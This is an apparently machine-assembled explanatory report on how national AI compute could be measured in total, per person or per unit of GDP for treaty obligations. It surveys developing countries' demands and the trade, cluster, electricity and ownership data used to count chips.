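# Absolute, per-person and per-GDP measures of national AI compute

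## What national AI compute is, and three ways to compare it

National AI compute is the processing power in a country that people use to train and run AI systems. The part that concerns governments is mostly in data centres, on specialised chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. If states ever agree on an AI treaty with different obligations for different countries, compute would be an obvious basis for setting those obligations. States would then have to choose whether to measure it in total, per person or per unit of economic output. The choice changes how countries rank. India's compute looks sizeable in total but tiny per person, while the reverse is true of Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

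### Chips, stocks and training runs

AI chips differ so much in speed that simply counting them is of little use. Researchers therefore convert them into H100-equivalents, a unit named after a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets one H100-equivalent at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A chip with half that speed counts as half a unit.

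The unit measures only peak speed, which can mislead. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the example of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market after American export rules tightened in October 2023. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but moves data in and out of memory very quickly, which is what counts when a finished model is answering users. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which equal only about 224,000 H100-equivalents, even though the H20 is arguably better than the H100 for serving a model. A total in H100-equivalents therefore understates the compute of any country that has bought such chips.

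A country's compute stock is all the AI computing power installed there, or held by owners based there, at a given date. The date is essential because stocks grow quickly. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026 one supplier, Broadcom, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents, roughly an eighth of the January total. A list of national stocks annexed to a treaty would be badly out of date within a year.

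A training run is something else: one continuous computation that produces an AI model. Its size is a number of operations, whereas a stock is a rate, operations per second. The two are related as the water in a tank is to the flow of the pump that filled it:

operations in a run = number of H100-equivalents × 989 trillion per second × seconds × share of peak speed achieved

Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. In theory, a country with a million H100-equivalents could perform that many in a little over an hour. No country could do so in practice, because its chips are spread across many buildings, belong to many firms and are busy with other work. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* divides the compute that leading developers use into research, training and inference (running finished models for customers).

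A country's stock of AI chips does not reveal the size of its largest training run. Suppose two countries each have a million H100-equivalents. One spreads them over a thousand sites that answer chatbot queries, while the other links half of them together to train a single model. Anyone worried about dangerous new models would worry far more about the second country. Most frontier developers use chips that belong to someone else, as Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* points out, and the owner may be in another country.

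### Why treaty drafters look to compute

Drafters would mostly prefer to regulate what an AI system can do. Scher and colleagues state this preference, but say they do not try because nobody can predict with confidence what a model will be capable of before it is trained. However, a developer can estimate the number of training operations beforehand, and an inspector can check it.

The hardware is also well suited to counting. AI chips are specialised and expensive, frontier development takes thousands of them, and most of the world's supply comes from Taiwan. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. There are precedents in arms control for basing a rule on this kind of number. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which left less room for arguments over wording than a ban on "large" tests would have.

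The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It also requires any cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility. The second limit makes the first harder to evade. Sixteen H100s running nonstop at full speed would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, and real systems fall well short of full speed, so someone cheating with a small hidden cluster would need much longer.

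Compute is still only an imperfect proxy for danger, because developers keep finding methods that need less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a training run of 10²⁴ operations two years from now would produce a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. This is a bigger problem for a fixed compute limit than for a comparison between countries on a single date, at least if the better methods spread to everyone. If one country keeps them to itself, a count of its chips understates what it can do with them.

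### Total, per person, per GDP

The absolute measure of a country's AI compute is its compute stock in H100-equivalents, C, or C as a share of the world total, which ranks countries in the same order. The per-person measure is C/P, where P is the country's population. The per-GDP measure is C/G, where G is its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything its economy produces in a year.

Two invented countries are enough to show what the divisor does. Orria is populous and fairly poor, Tellan small and rich.

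| | Orria | Tellan | Which is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, C (H100-equivalents) | 500,000 | 100,000 | Orria, 5 times |
| Population, P | 500 million | 5 million | |
| GDP, G | $5 trillion | $400 billion | |
| C/P (per million people) | 1,000 | 20,000 | Tellan, 20 times |
| C/G (per billion dollars) | 100 | 250 | Tellan, 2.5 times |

Orria has five times as much compute as Tellan and one-twentieth as much per person. The per-GDP gap is much narrower than the per-person gap because the two ratios differ by exactly one factor, income per person:

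C/G = (C/P) ÷ (G/P)

Income per person is eight times as high in Tellan ($80,000) as in Orria ($10,000). Tellan has 20 times as much compute per person, so it has 20 / 8 = 2.5 times as much per dollar of GDP. Dividing by GDP instead of population shrinks a rich country's lead, on the ground that a rich country has more of everything.

The per-GDP and per-person measures can rank countries differently. If Tellan had only 30,000 H100-equivalents, it would still have six times as much compute per person as Orria (6,000 H100-equivalents per million people against 1,000), but less per billion dollars of GDP (75 against 100). With Orria's stock held fixed, Tellan overtakes it per person at 5,000 H100-equivalents, per GDP at 40,000 and in total only at 500,000. If Tellan's stock is between 5,000 and 500,000, a negotiator can put either country first by choosing the measure.

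Splitting a country into equal parts reduces C for each part but leaves the ratios unchanged. If Orria broke up into ten equal states, each would hold 50,000 H100-equivalents, half of Tellan's stock, and would rank below Tellan on the absolute measure. Each state's compute per person and per dollar of GDP would be the same as Orria's had been. That drop in rank may be unobjectionable to someone who sees a treaty as a bargain between states, but it is harder to accept for someone who thinks duties and claims ultimately belong to people.

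### Shared duties, unequal amounts

Environmental law already has a principle for asking different amounts of different states. The Rio Declaration of 1992 speaks of "common but differentiated responsibilities", and the UN climate convention of the same year adds "respective capabilities". The combined phrase gives two grounds for asking more of a country: it has contributed more to the problem, or it has more money and technology with which to act. In 1992 both grounds applied to roughly the same industrial countries, so negotiators did not have to separate them. But they can apply to different countries, since a rich country may pollute little and a poor one a lot. Neither text specifies what, if anything, to divide a country's emissions by when comparing it with others. The climate convention's preamble mentions both the industrial countries' large share of total emissions and the developing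 countries' low emissions per person, and the later argument for equal shares per person developed from the second point.

When these ideas are applied to AI, C looks like a measure of contribution and G like a measure of ability. The match is only approximate, because chips are both a possible source of danger and a valuable asset, so a large stock of them could count as contribution or as ability.

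How much that matters depends on what a treaty allocates. It might impose preventive duties, which require countries to limit, inspect or report AI development to reduce danger. It might impose financing duties, which require them to pay for shared institutions or for other countries' access and compliance. Or it might distribute access to compute itself. The drafters need not use the same measure for all three.

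Existing proposals mostly avoid choosing between these measures. Scher and colleagues would limit each training run to 10²⁴ operations, regardless of a state's total compute, though inspectors would naturally spend their time where the chips are. The members of an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would fund the regular budget in their draft and decide how to divide the payments. Narayanan and Danish (2026), in the South Centre's *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact*, describe a $3 billion Global Fund for AI that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for in February 2026. Among other things, the fund would pay for affordable computing power in developing countries. In a report on voluntary financing, Guterres describes its aim as a minimum of skills, compute, data and models for every country.

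A low figure reduces a country's duties but strengthens its claim to access, so governments have a stake in which measure is used for both. Orria would want the per-person count throughout, because it reduces what Orria owes and increases what it can ask for. Tellan would want the total for the same reasons.

### Where matters stand

No international agreement now in force appears to assign duties to states according to their compute. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on AI, opened for signature in September 2024 but is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May, and Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an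 article on a Hungarian business site, reported in September that this was still the only one. LexBlog explains that the treaty takes effect only after a further three months, so even if the remaining ratifications had all come that September, it could not have entered into force before January 2027.

The answer would be the same if the convention entered into force, because its scope clause places obligations on "each Party" and covers AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whatever the size of a country's data centres. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) describes the whole convention as principles-based and technology-neutral. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but the resulting duties fall on the companies that supply the models.

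The United States and China have the most compute, but two reports on their recent AI agreements don't mention duties tied to it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping decided in September 2026 to set up a channel for talks on AI safety. In November they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The United States would owe the most under an absolute measure, and Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

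One remaining opening is the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all governments whose remit includes high-performance computing capacity in developing countries. Delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva in July 2026, and the forum will meet again in New York in May 2027, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The other is the "Manchester Compact" that Britain, which takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, wants members to sign that November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published after Prime Minister Andy Burnham addressed a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026, lists four guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use. None of the four mentions compute.

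## Finding out what developing countries are asking for

Developing countries hold most of the seats at the UN, and many of their governments describe the distribution of AI as unfair. Their public statements since 2025 mostly ask for computing power, money, training and a say in the rules, rather than for a treaty that counts compute per person, as India has long asked negotiators to count carbon emissions. The comparison with climate duties comes mainly from analysts and campaigners.

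### How to read a claim about fairness

With any such claim, it helps to ask who is making it, what they want others to share and which measure of compute it relies on. Cassava Technologies, an African technology company, points out that Africa has nearly one in five of the world's people but less than 1% of its data-centre capacity. Per person, this puts Africa at roughly a twentieth of the world average or lower. Cassava is building an AI data centre with Nvidia chips and uses the comparison to argue for investment. The comparison has no bearing on what African states should owe under a treaty.

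Most claims by developing countries amount to one of three demands. The first is for access to compute, which requires only a measure of need. The second is that those who have most should pay, which requires some way to identify the payers, such as total compute or national income. The third is that countries with little compute per person should have lighter duties. Only this demand requires a treaty to divide a country's compute by its population before deciding its duties.

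### Access to compute

The international AI summits began in 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, with a meeting on the extreme risks of advanced AI. *From Safety to Impact* (Bhatt, 2026) describes how the agenda had moved to adoption and development by the time India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026. In that summit's declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026), the participants recognise the importance of making AI resources cheaper and easier to obtain, so that all countries can develop and use AI. They also take note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which they describe as voluntary and non-binding. The declaration doesn't specify an amount of compute, who would pay for it, or a ratio.

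Ninety countries endorsed it, including the United States, China, India, the UAE and Singapore. These five would rank very differently under the three measures, but they could all sign because the text doesn't commit them to anything. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence that they agree about fairness.

The leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that began with Brazil, Russia, India and China, used stronger language in July 2025. They asserted that all countries have a right to develop and use AI, whatever their stage of development, and called for easier access to critical components and finance. If every country holds this right equally, it does not depend on population or GDP. The group's foreign ministers, chaired by India, again mentioned equitable access to resources that September, according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025).

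At the UN, most developing countries negotiate through the Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 members that issues joint statements with China. At the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, the Group of 77 (2026) listed computing capacity among the gaps to close, along with data, energy and skilled people. It asked for technology transfer, permanent programmes to train people and build institutions, and voluntary financing. The South Centre similarly asked for benefit-sharing in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Indian minister Kirti Vardhan Singh also spoke of shared benefits and capacity gaps, according to NDTV's *India Calls for Human-Centric, Inclusive AI Governance at UN Global Dialogue*.

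According to NeGD's *AI Resources Must Be Directed Towards Clearly Defined Public-Interest Outcomes* (2026), an Indian government notice, the working report launched at the Indian summit, *Opening Up Computational Resources for New AI Futures*, is about how to make advanced compute accessible and affordable for the Global South, a loose name for developing countries. Saurabh Garg, the official who launched the report, had chaired the summit's working group on AI resources alongside Kenya and Egypt. At the launch, Garg proposed a voluntary platform, Maitri, through which countries could share compute, data and models, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). He also said that most countries wanted "agency" in AI as well as access to it.

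At the same session, Shikoh Gitau, founder of the technology firm Qhala, said Africa needs 2.5 million hours a year on GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. The continent has about 5% of that. Gitau's figure equals about 285 GPUs running continuously for a year. India's public programme, with more than 38,000 GPUs, could supply those hours in under three days. India's Press Information Bureau gives the programme's price as ₹65 an hour, less than a dollar, so the 2.5 million hours would cost less than $2.5 million.

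Such a small estimate for a continent of about 1.5 billion people presumably covers only researchers and firms that are ready to use the chips. But even if the real need is a hundred times larger, a programme the size of India's could meet it, and nobody would first have to agree on how to rank countries. Gitau's index of demand also doesn't simply follow population. Nigeria comes first because it has many internet users and strong online commerce, although its unreliable power supply makes it less ready to host data centres.

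Other speakers disagreed about what to share. Martin Tisné, who founded the organisation Current AI, warned of "white elephant" data centres that stand idle for lack of local data and skills. Shaun Seow of the Philanthropy Asia Alliance argued that delays of 50 to 100 milliseconds make it impractical for distant countries such as India and Indonesia to share machines. Such delays are an obstacle for services that must respond instantly, but much less of one for training a model. The form of access could also affect a country's later duties under a treaty that counted chips by location. A new data centre would add to the country's compute stock and so to its duties, but renting time on machines abroad would not.

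Compute also costs more in some places than in others. The South Centre brief on the summit cites estimates that each megawatt of data-centre capacity can cost 10–20% more to build in Africa than globally, and that tropical heat often raises maintenance costs by 15–25% compared with temperate regions. If a fund gave every country the same sum, the money would buy less compute in many African countries than elsewhere.

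Per-person figures appear in this debate as evidence of need. *From Divide to Delivery*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, proposes that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund include "compute capacity per capita" among the indicators they track for each country. A low figure would help a government argue for investment. The paper does not suggest using the figure to reduce a country's obligations under an AI treaty.

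### Making those with the most pay

Campaign groups have been more willing than governments to say that someone should have to pay. Just before the Geneva meeting, two civil-society networks, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, called for common but differentiated responsibilities in international AI cooperation in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). The networks have 45 and 26 member organisations respectively, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026). They want global commitments to fund locally led AI infrastructure in the South, and a "CERN for AI", a shared public computing facility named after the European physics laboratory.

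It is less clear who would pay. Lean (2026) reports in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* that developed and developing countries would have different responsibilities. But the networks also complain that a handful of American and Chinese companies control more than 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity. China would be one of the largest payers if payments were based on total compute, but could claim to be a recipient if they were based on the older division into developed and developing countries.

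The Group of 77 speaks jointly with China, which may be one reason it has not proposed a formula. In January, the Group of 77 (2026) asked for finance, training and technology "in particular from developed to developing countries". In its July statement, it did not say who should pay. A voluntary fund can work without a formula, because each donor chooses its own contribution.

Some claims to payment rest on what African countries supply to the AI industry and have little to do with how much compute anyone owns. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, the Democratic Republic of Congo's prime minister linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt, and South Africa's foreign minister connected Africa's minerals to its stake in the rules for AI.

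A policy brief from T20 Brasil, the think-tank forum that advised the G20 during Brazil's presidency in 2024, recommends compensating communities and countries affected by data centres and limiting the energy and water used by very large ones. A country with many foreign-owned data centres could receive money because of them under the compensation scheme, but would have to pay under a treaty that charged states for the chips on their territory. The brief proposes no ratio for setting the compensation or the limits, and the limits would apply to individual sites regardless of the country's total.

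### Lighter duties for countries with little per person

*Common but Different Futures* (Ray, 2021), written by Trisha Ray for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, is an early attempt to apply the climate principle to AI. Ray argues that a few rich countries dominate AI and that its growth will produce large emissions. She expects the unfairness of earlier climate agreements to recur if those countries and their companies also decide how to measure the emissions. She illustrates the concentration with absolute figures: the United States had an average of 39.5% of the "availability zones", or groups of data centres, of four big cloud companies.

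Ray recommends that researchers collect detailed local data on AI's environmental impact, that regulators in different regions adopt complementary standards for AI emissions, and that developing countries "explore" common but differentiated responsibilities in the context of AI's climate impact. A month later, in a summary with the same title, Ray (2022) described this last idea as a revival of the principle.

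The proposal covers only the emissions from AI. It does not address dangerous models, and it includes no formula or schedule of duties. Ray explains the principle in terms of accumulated emissions and differences in countries' finance and technology, and uses no per-person measure. An analyst who wanted to use the principle to justify lighter safety duties for countries with little compute per person would have to replace emissions with chips, climate damage with the dangers of AI, and history and wealth with population. Each substitution needs its own argument, and Ray does not make these arguments.

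The recommendation on standards is also in tension with the one on differentiated duties. Ray warns that if rules differ between countries, companies may move their operations to "carbon havens" with lax regulation. Similarly, if a populous country had few AI safety duties because its compute per person was low, developers could build there to avoid stricter rules elsewhere.

No government appears to have asked for AI duties to scale with compute per person or per unit of GDP, though analysts could extend climate diplomacy to make that demand. The New Delhi declaration, the 2025 BRICS leaders' statement and the Group of 77's statements of January and July 2026 contain no such request, and they do not mention common but differentiated responsibilities. Jahangir and Hendrix's account of the September speeches does not include the request either. A government may have made it in a less prominent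 submission or in private.

When governments do talk about restrictions, they mostly object to other countries controlling the technology. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, refused to give up the country's technological future to "paranoia". Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted every state to have a chance to shape the rules. T20 Brasil opposes devices that would let one government monitor or switch off another's chips remotely, unless countries agree to them. A per-person formula would satisfy none of these objections, because it could give a country light duties under rules that the country had no part in writing.

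The Group of 77's July statement comes closest to leaving room for duties that differ between countries. The group wants respect for "national circumstances" and development priorities, and insists that principles such as transparency and human oversight come with practical support so that all countries can implement them. Ray notes that the 2015 Paris climate agreement lets each country set its pledge by its own assessment of its "national circumstances". A government could later use the same phrase to argue for lighter AI duties, citing a small population, a weak economy or a lack of inspectors as easily as low compute per person.

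Developing countries also have little reason yet to ask for lighter obligations, because the AI texts they have endorsed are voluntary. In the climate talks, by contrast, they argued over how to divide emissions while negotiators were considering binding cuts.

### Why developing countries want different things

Developing countries would find it hard to agree on a common demand in any case. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, sorts them by what they can do in AI and what they want from its governance. Most African Union members put development first. The Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN tries to balance competing sets of rules. India, Brazil, the UAE and Saudi Arabia seek more control over their own technology and regulation, while Pacific and Caribbean island states work largely through regional and international bodies.

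These political groups do not match the rankings that a treaty formula would produce. India and the UAE are in the same group, but India has more than a hundred times as many people, so a per-person rule would favour India and count heavily against the UAE. ASEAN includes Singapore as well as Laos and Cambodia, which have far less compute. India would have the most obvious interest in a per-person measure, but its recent UN statements on AI emphasise national control and shared benefits. One of its officials also proposed Maitri, and a government that hopes to lead such a scheme may not want to draw attention to how little compute it has.

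Small countries that host many data centres have the opposite interest. A per-person rule would raise their rank even if foreign companies owned the chips and foreign customers used them. According to IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026), Mohamad Haji Hasan, the foreign minister of Malaysia, a larger host, told the UN that the Global South could not become merely "a destination for data centres" and that developing countries should not bear the costs in water, energy and land while the main profits went elsewhere. For such a country, whether a treaty assigns chips to their host, their owner or their users could matter as much as whether it divides the total by population or GDP.

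States with almost no compute have little to gain from any discount, because their stock is close to zero in total, per person and usually per unit of GDP. The exception is a very small economy where a foreign company builds a data centre. A country with a GDP of $10 billion would need only 2,500 H100-equivalents to match the per-GDP figure of Tellan, the rich invented country with 100,000. Apart from such cases, these governments have much more at stake in access and funding. Cai and Guan put internet use at about 41% of the population in Nigeria and 32% in Rwanda, against more than 95% in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia. They argue that for many developing countries, crop warnings, public health and schooling are more pressing than catastrophic risks from frontier models.

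Cai and Guan expect the more capable countries to pursue industrial strength and influence over standards, and the others to seek infrastructure and development finance. They therefore doubt that the Global South will soon act as a single bloc, and expect loose coalitions on particular issues, including the price of compute. BRICS, whose members include China, India, the UAE and Ethiopia, has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, acknowledges in Digital Watch's *AI governance talks deepen as BRICS aligns national approaches* that the group has no common AI rules.

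## Counting a country's compute before dividing it

Any error in the count of a country's compute carries over when the count is divided by population or GDP. If the count is 40% too high, both ratios are 40% too high. The rankings would not change if every country's count were wrong by the same proportion. But the errors differ between countries, and they can be proportionally largest in small countries whose data centres serve foreigners.

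Researchers estimate national compute from trade records, lists of known sites, electricity use and companies' chip purchases. The estimates agree fairly well for the United States but poorly for China.

### Trade records

In October 2026, Epoch AI launched a database that combines customs records with estimates of domestic production. The basic sum for each country is:

chips supplied = imports + domestic production − exports

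The researcher then converts each type of chip into H100-equivalents. Since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch AI's figures, puts the American share of new compute at 60–63% a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The American share of the newest compute is therefore higher than its overall share. China received 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the computing power, because its chips are slower on average. A treaty that counted chips instead of computing power would nearly double China's measured share.

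Customs data miss many AI chips because a chip is recorded as a chip only if it travels separately, and many arrive already installed in servers. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from an American think tank, reports that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips of all kinds, but that its own production and reported chip imports account for only half of that. The rest arrives inside finished goods. In OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, the leading importers of processor chips in 2023 were Hong Kong, China, Singapore and South Korea. Ranking countries by those imports would badly underrate the United States. An analyst also has to track servers and estimate which chips are inside them.

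Smuggling adds to the error, though customs records can sometimes reveal it. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Chips exported in breach of American rules can evidently still appear in Chinese import statistics. Epoch AI separately estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. Even the high end of the range is small relative to the American stock, but the uncertainty makes a large difference to estimates of China's.

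### Why Singapore looks bigger than it is

Trade records are least reliable for trading hubs. Singapore is one of the largest importers of processor chips but is also among the top ten exporters of AI-related goods, according to Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. Many of these goods are presumably passing through.

Suppose a hub imports 100,000 chips and re-exports 95,000, keeping 5,000. If customs officers miss 3% of the exports, they will record only 92,150, and the hub will appear to have kept 7,850 chips, 57% more than it did. The same error would barely change the estimate for a country that keeps nearly everything it imports. Re-exports also inflate world totals. UN statistics treat Hong Kong and mainland China separately, as AEI points out, so a chip that reaches the mainland through Hong Kong is counted twice.

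A chip company's revenue by billing address is misleading for a different reason. It shows where customers handle their purchasing. A multinational can pay through its Singapore office for chips that go straight to a data centre in Malaysia or the United States. The sale then appears under Singapore, even if the parent company is based elsewhere.

It can be hard to decide which country a chip purchase belongs to. The cloud company Megaspeed, for example, is based in Singapore, has Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries and has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. According to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, American authorities have spent more than two years investigating whether it diverted chips to China. Depending on what they find, the chips could belong in different countries' totals. A tally by billing address would probably assign them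 all to Singapore, whose small population would make the per-person figure very large.

### Known sites and their electricity

Another method is to list the sites themselves. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues looked for large clusters of AI chips in company announcements, existing lists of supercomputers and records of notable AI models. The United States had about 75% of the computing power they found, and China 15%.

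They estimate that their list covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity as of March 2025, but believe that the distribution is broadly representative. That holds only if they found a similar fraction of each country's compute. If they found 20% of American compute, 10% of Chinese compute and 15% of everyone else's, the true shares would be about 63% for the United States and 25% for China. Swapping the American and Chinese percentages would make the shares 84% and 8%. Nobody has shown that coverage is so uneven, but Google publishes little about its own chips. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used Epoch AI's data on clusters, treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound.

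The list also excludes clusters with less than 1% of the leading cluster's computing power when they start running. By March 2025, when the leader had 200,000 chips, this meant a minimum of roughly 2,000 chips of the same kind. A country with ten clusters of 1,000 H100s each would have scored zero. For a small country with one or two large sites, a single missed announcement could also produce a score of zero.

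Large sites also appear in permits and grid records, which allow researchers to estimate compute from electricity. For *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) compiled an inventory of 9,946 data centres and identified the AI-oriented ones from direct evidence or from features such as liquid cooling and densely packed racks. In 2024, those sites had a capacity of 13.8 gigawatts (GW), 67% of it in the United States. China and South Korea together used about 13% of the electricity, so China alone must have used less than that.

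One inventory of AI facilities gives a narrow range for the world's AI electricity use in 2024, from 54.8 to 59.1 terawatt-hours. The range covers uncertainty about factors such as start dates and how heavily each site runs, but not about whether the inventory includes the right sites. Of 451 candidate facilities, 181 had specific public evidence of AI use. The inventory also includes mixed sites, where some of the power goes to ordinary computing.

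Converting power into compute introduces further errors. A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips, according to Epoch AI, because servers, cooling and other equipment need electricity too. Computing per watt also rises, by a factor of 1.34 a year in leading clusters, according to Pilz and colleagues. At that rate, a gigawatt of capacity built in 2026 does about 1.8 times as much computing as one built in 2024. A count based on power therefore overstates the compute of a country with older chips.

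### Companies' purchases

The last method starts with chip sales. Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but rarely the number of chips it has sold, so Epoch AI divides the revenue by estimated prices. For one recent type of chip, it uses a range of $33,000 to $42,000. At those prices, revenue of $36 billion would correspond to between 860,000 and 1.1 million chips. Nvidia's chief executive disclosed that the company had shipped 3 million of its Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, which allows a rare check on the method. Epoch AI's model gave 2.54 million, about 15% too few.

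Researchers then use company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports to estimate how many chips each buyer has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's compute, including about a quarter owned by Google. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and compute they rented abroad.

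These figures don't show where the chips are, and large American companies often build data centres in other countries. They can also count chips as sold months before the chips are in use, because a supplier usually books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers.

| Evidence | Date | United States | China | Country credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
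| Customs and production (Epoch AI) | 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | about 10% | Host |
| Known clusters (Pilz and colleagues) | March 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Host |
| Electricity (Xie and colleagues) | 2024 | 67% of capacity | under 13% of consumption | Host |
| Chip ownership (Epoch AI) | End of 2025 | over 70% for five companies | just over 5% | Owner |

The American share hardly depends on the method, but the highest estimate of China's share is nearly three times the lowest. China's compute per person or per unit of GDP would vary just as much.

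Some of the disagreement comes from what each method leaves out. Chinese companies' 5% was roughly 1 million H100-equivalents out of about 20 million worldwide. Adding the median estimate for smuggled chips brings China to about 1.7 million, or 8%, close to the customs figure. In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated 2.8 million, about an eighth of the world total, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Its estimate is higher partly because it includes chips that Chinese firms use in other countries.

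The choice of unit also matters. Epoch AI compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers where the chips support them, while the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, while peak computing power grew 2.6-fold. A country could gain or lose from a change of index, depending on its mix of chips.

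### Host, owner and user

Even a perfect inventory of chips would not settle which country each one belongs to. The American company Oracle has a data centre in Batam, Indonesia, which ChinaTalk links to Chinese tenants. A treaty could reasonably assign its chips to Indonesia, where they are located, to the United States, where their owner is based, or to China, where their users are probably based. If the treaty let each country choose its own rule, some chips would be counted twice and others not at all.

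The same problem affects the rest of the AI industry. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records which countries have a place in each. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies are linked to one position, while four activities take place in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov warn that neither a company's headquarters nor its location establishes that a government has control.

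Counting compute by owner instead of by host country can decide a small country's ranking, though it may change a large country's total only slightly. Suppose an American company owns 80,000 of the 100,000 H100-equivalents in Tellan, the small, rich country invented earlier. If compute is counted by host, Tellan has 250 H100-equivalents per billion dollars of GDP, against 100 in populous Orria. If it is counted by owner, Tellan has only 50 and falls below Orria, and its compute drops from 20,000 to 4,000 H100-equivalents per million people. The American total would rise by less than 1%.

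The most important real case is Chinese firms renting compute abroad. A data centre in Johor, Malaysia, can legally hold Nvidia chips "while a customer in Shenzhen logs in", as an investor puts it in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026). In November 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that remote access provided roughly a fifth of China's compute, and about a third of the compute in clusters that can train the most advanced models, or some 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

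Assigning these chips to their users would therefore make China's total about a quarter larger. The effect on Malaysia could be much greater. Three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. From January to October 2026, sites in Johor and Batam together added about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, equal to a quarter of ChinaTalk's April estimate for all of China.

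ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative, and its April estimate of the remote share was more than a third. Rental contracts are mostly private and can end quickly. Oracle reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent for five years, then cancelled in early November after American officials raised concerns. Such a cancellation immediately changes a count that assigns chips to the user's country, even though no chips move.

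India's position could also change. In *Hyperscaler Heaven?* (October 2026), Rhodium Group expects the country's operational data-centre capacity to at least triple in three years. Investors have committed more than $300 billion over the past year, attracted partly by a 20-year tax holiday. But Indian demand is lagging, and existing compute is underused even at subsidised prices, so Rhodium Group expects the new data centres to serve mainly clients abroad. It says Chinese developers would be keen to rent the spare capacity if American rules allowed it. A treaty that counted chips by host country would assign all this growth to India, including machines that do little for Indian users.

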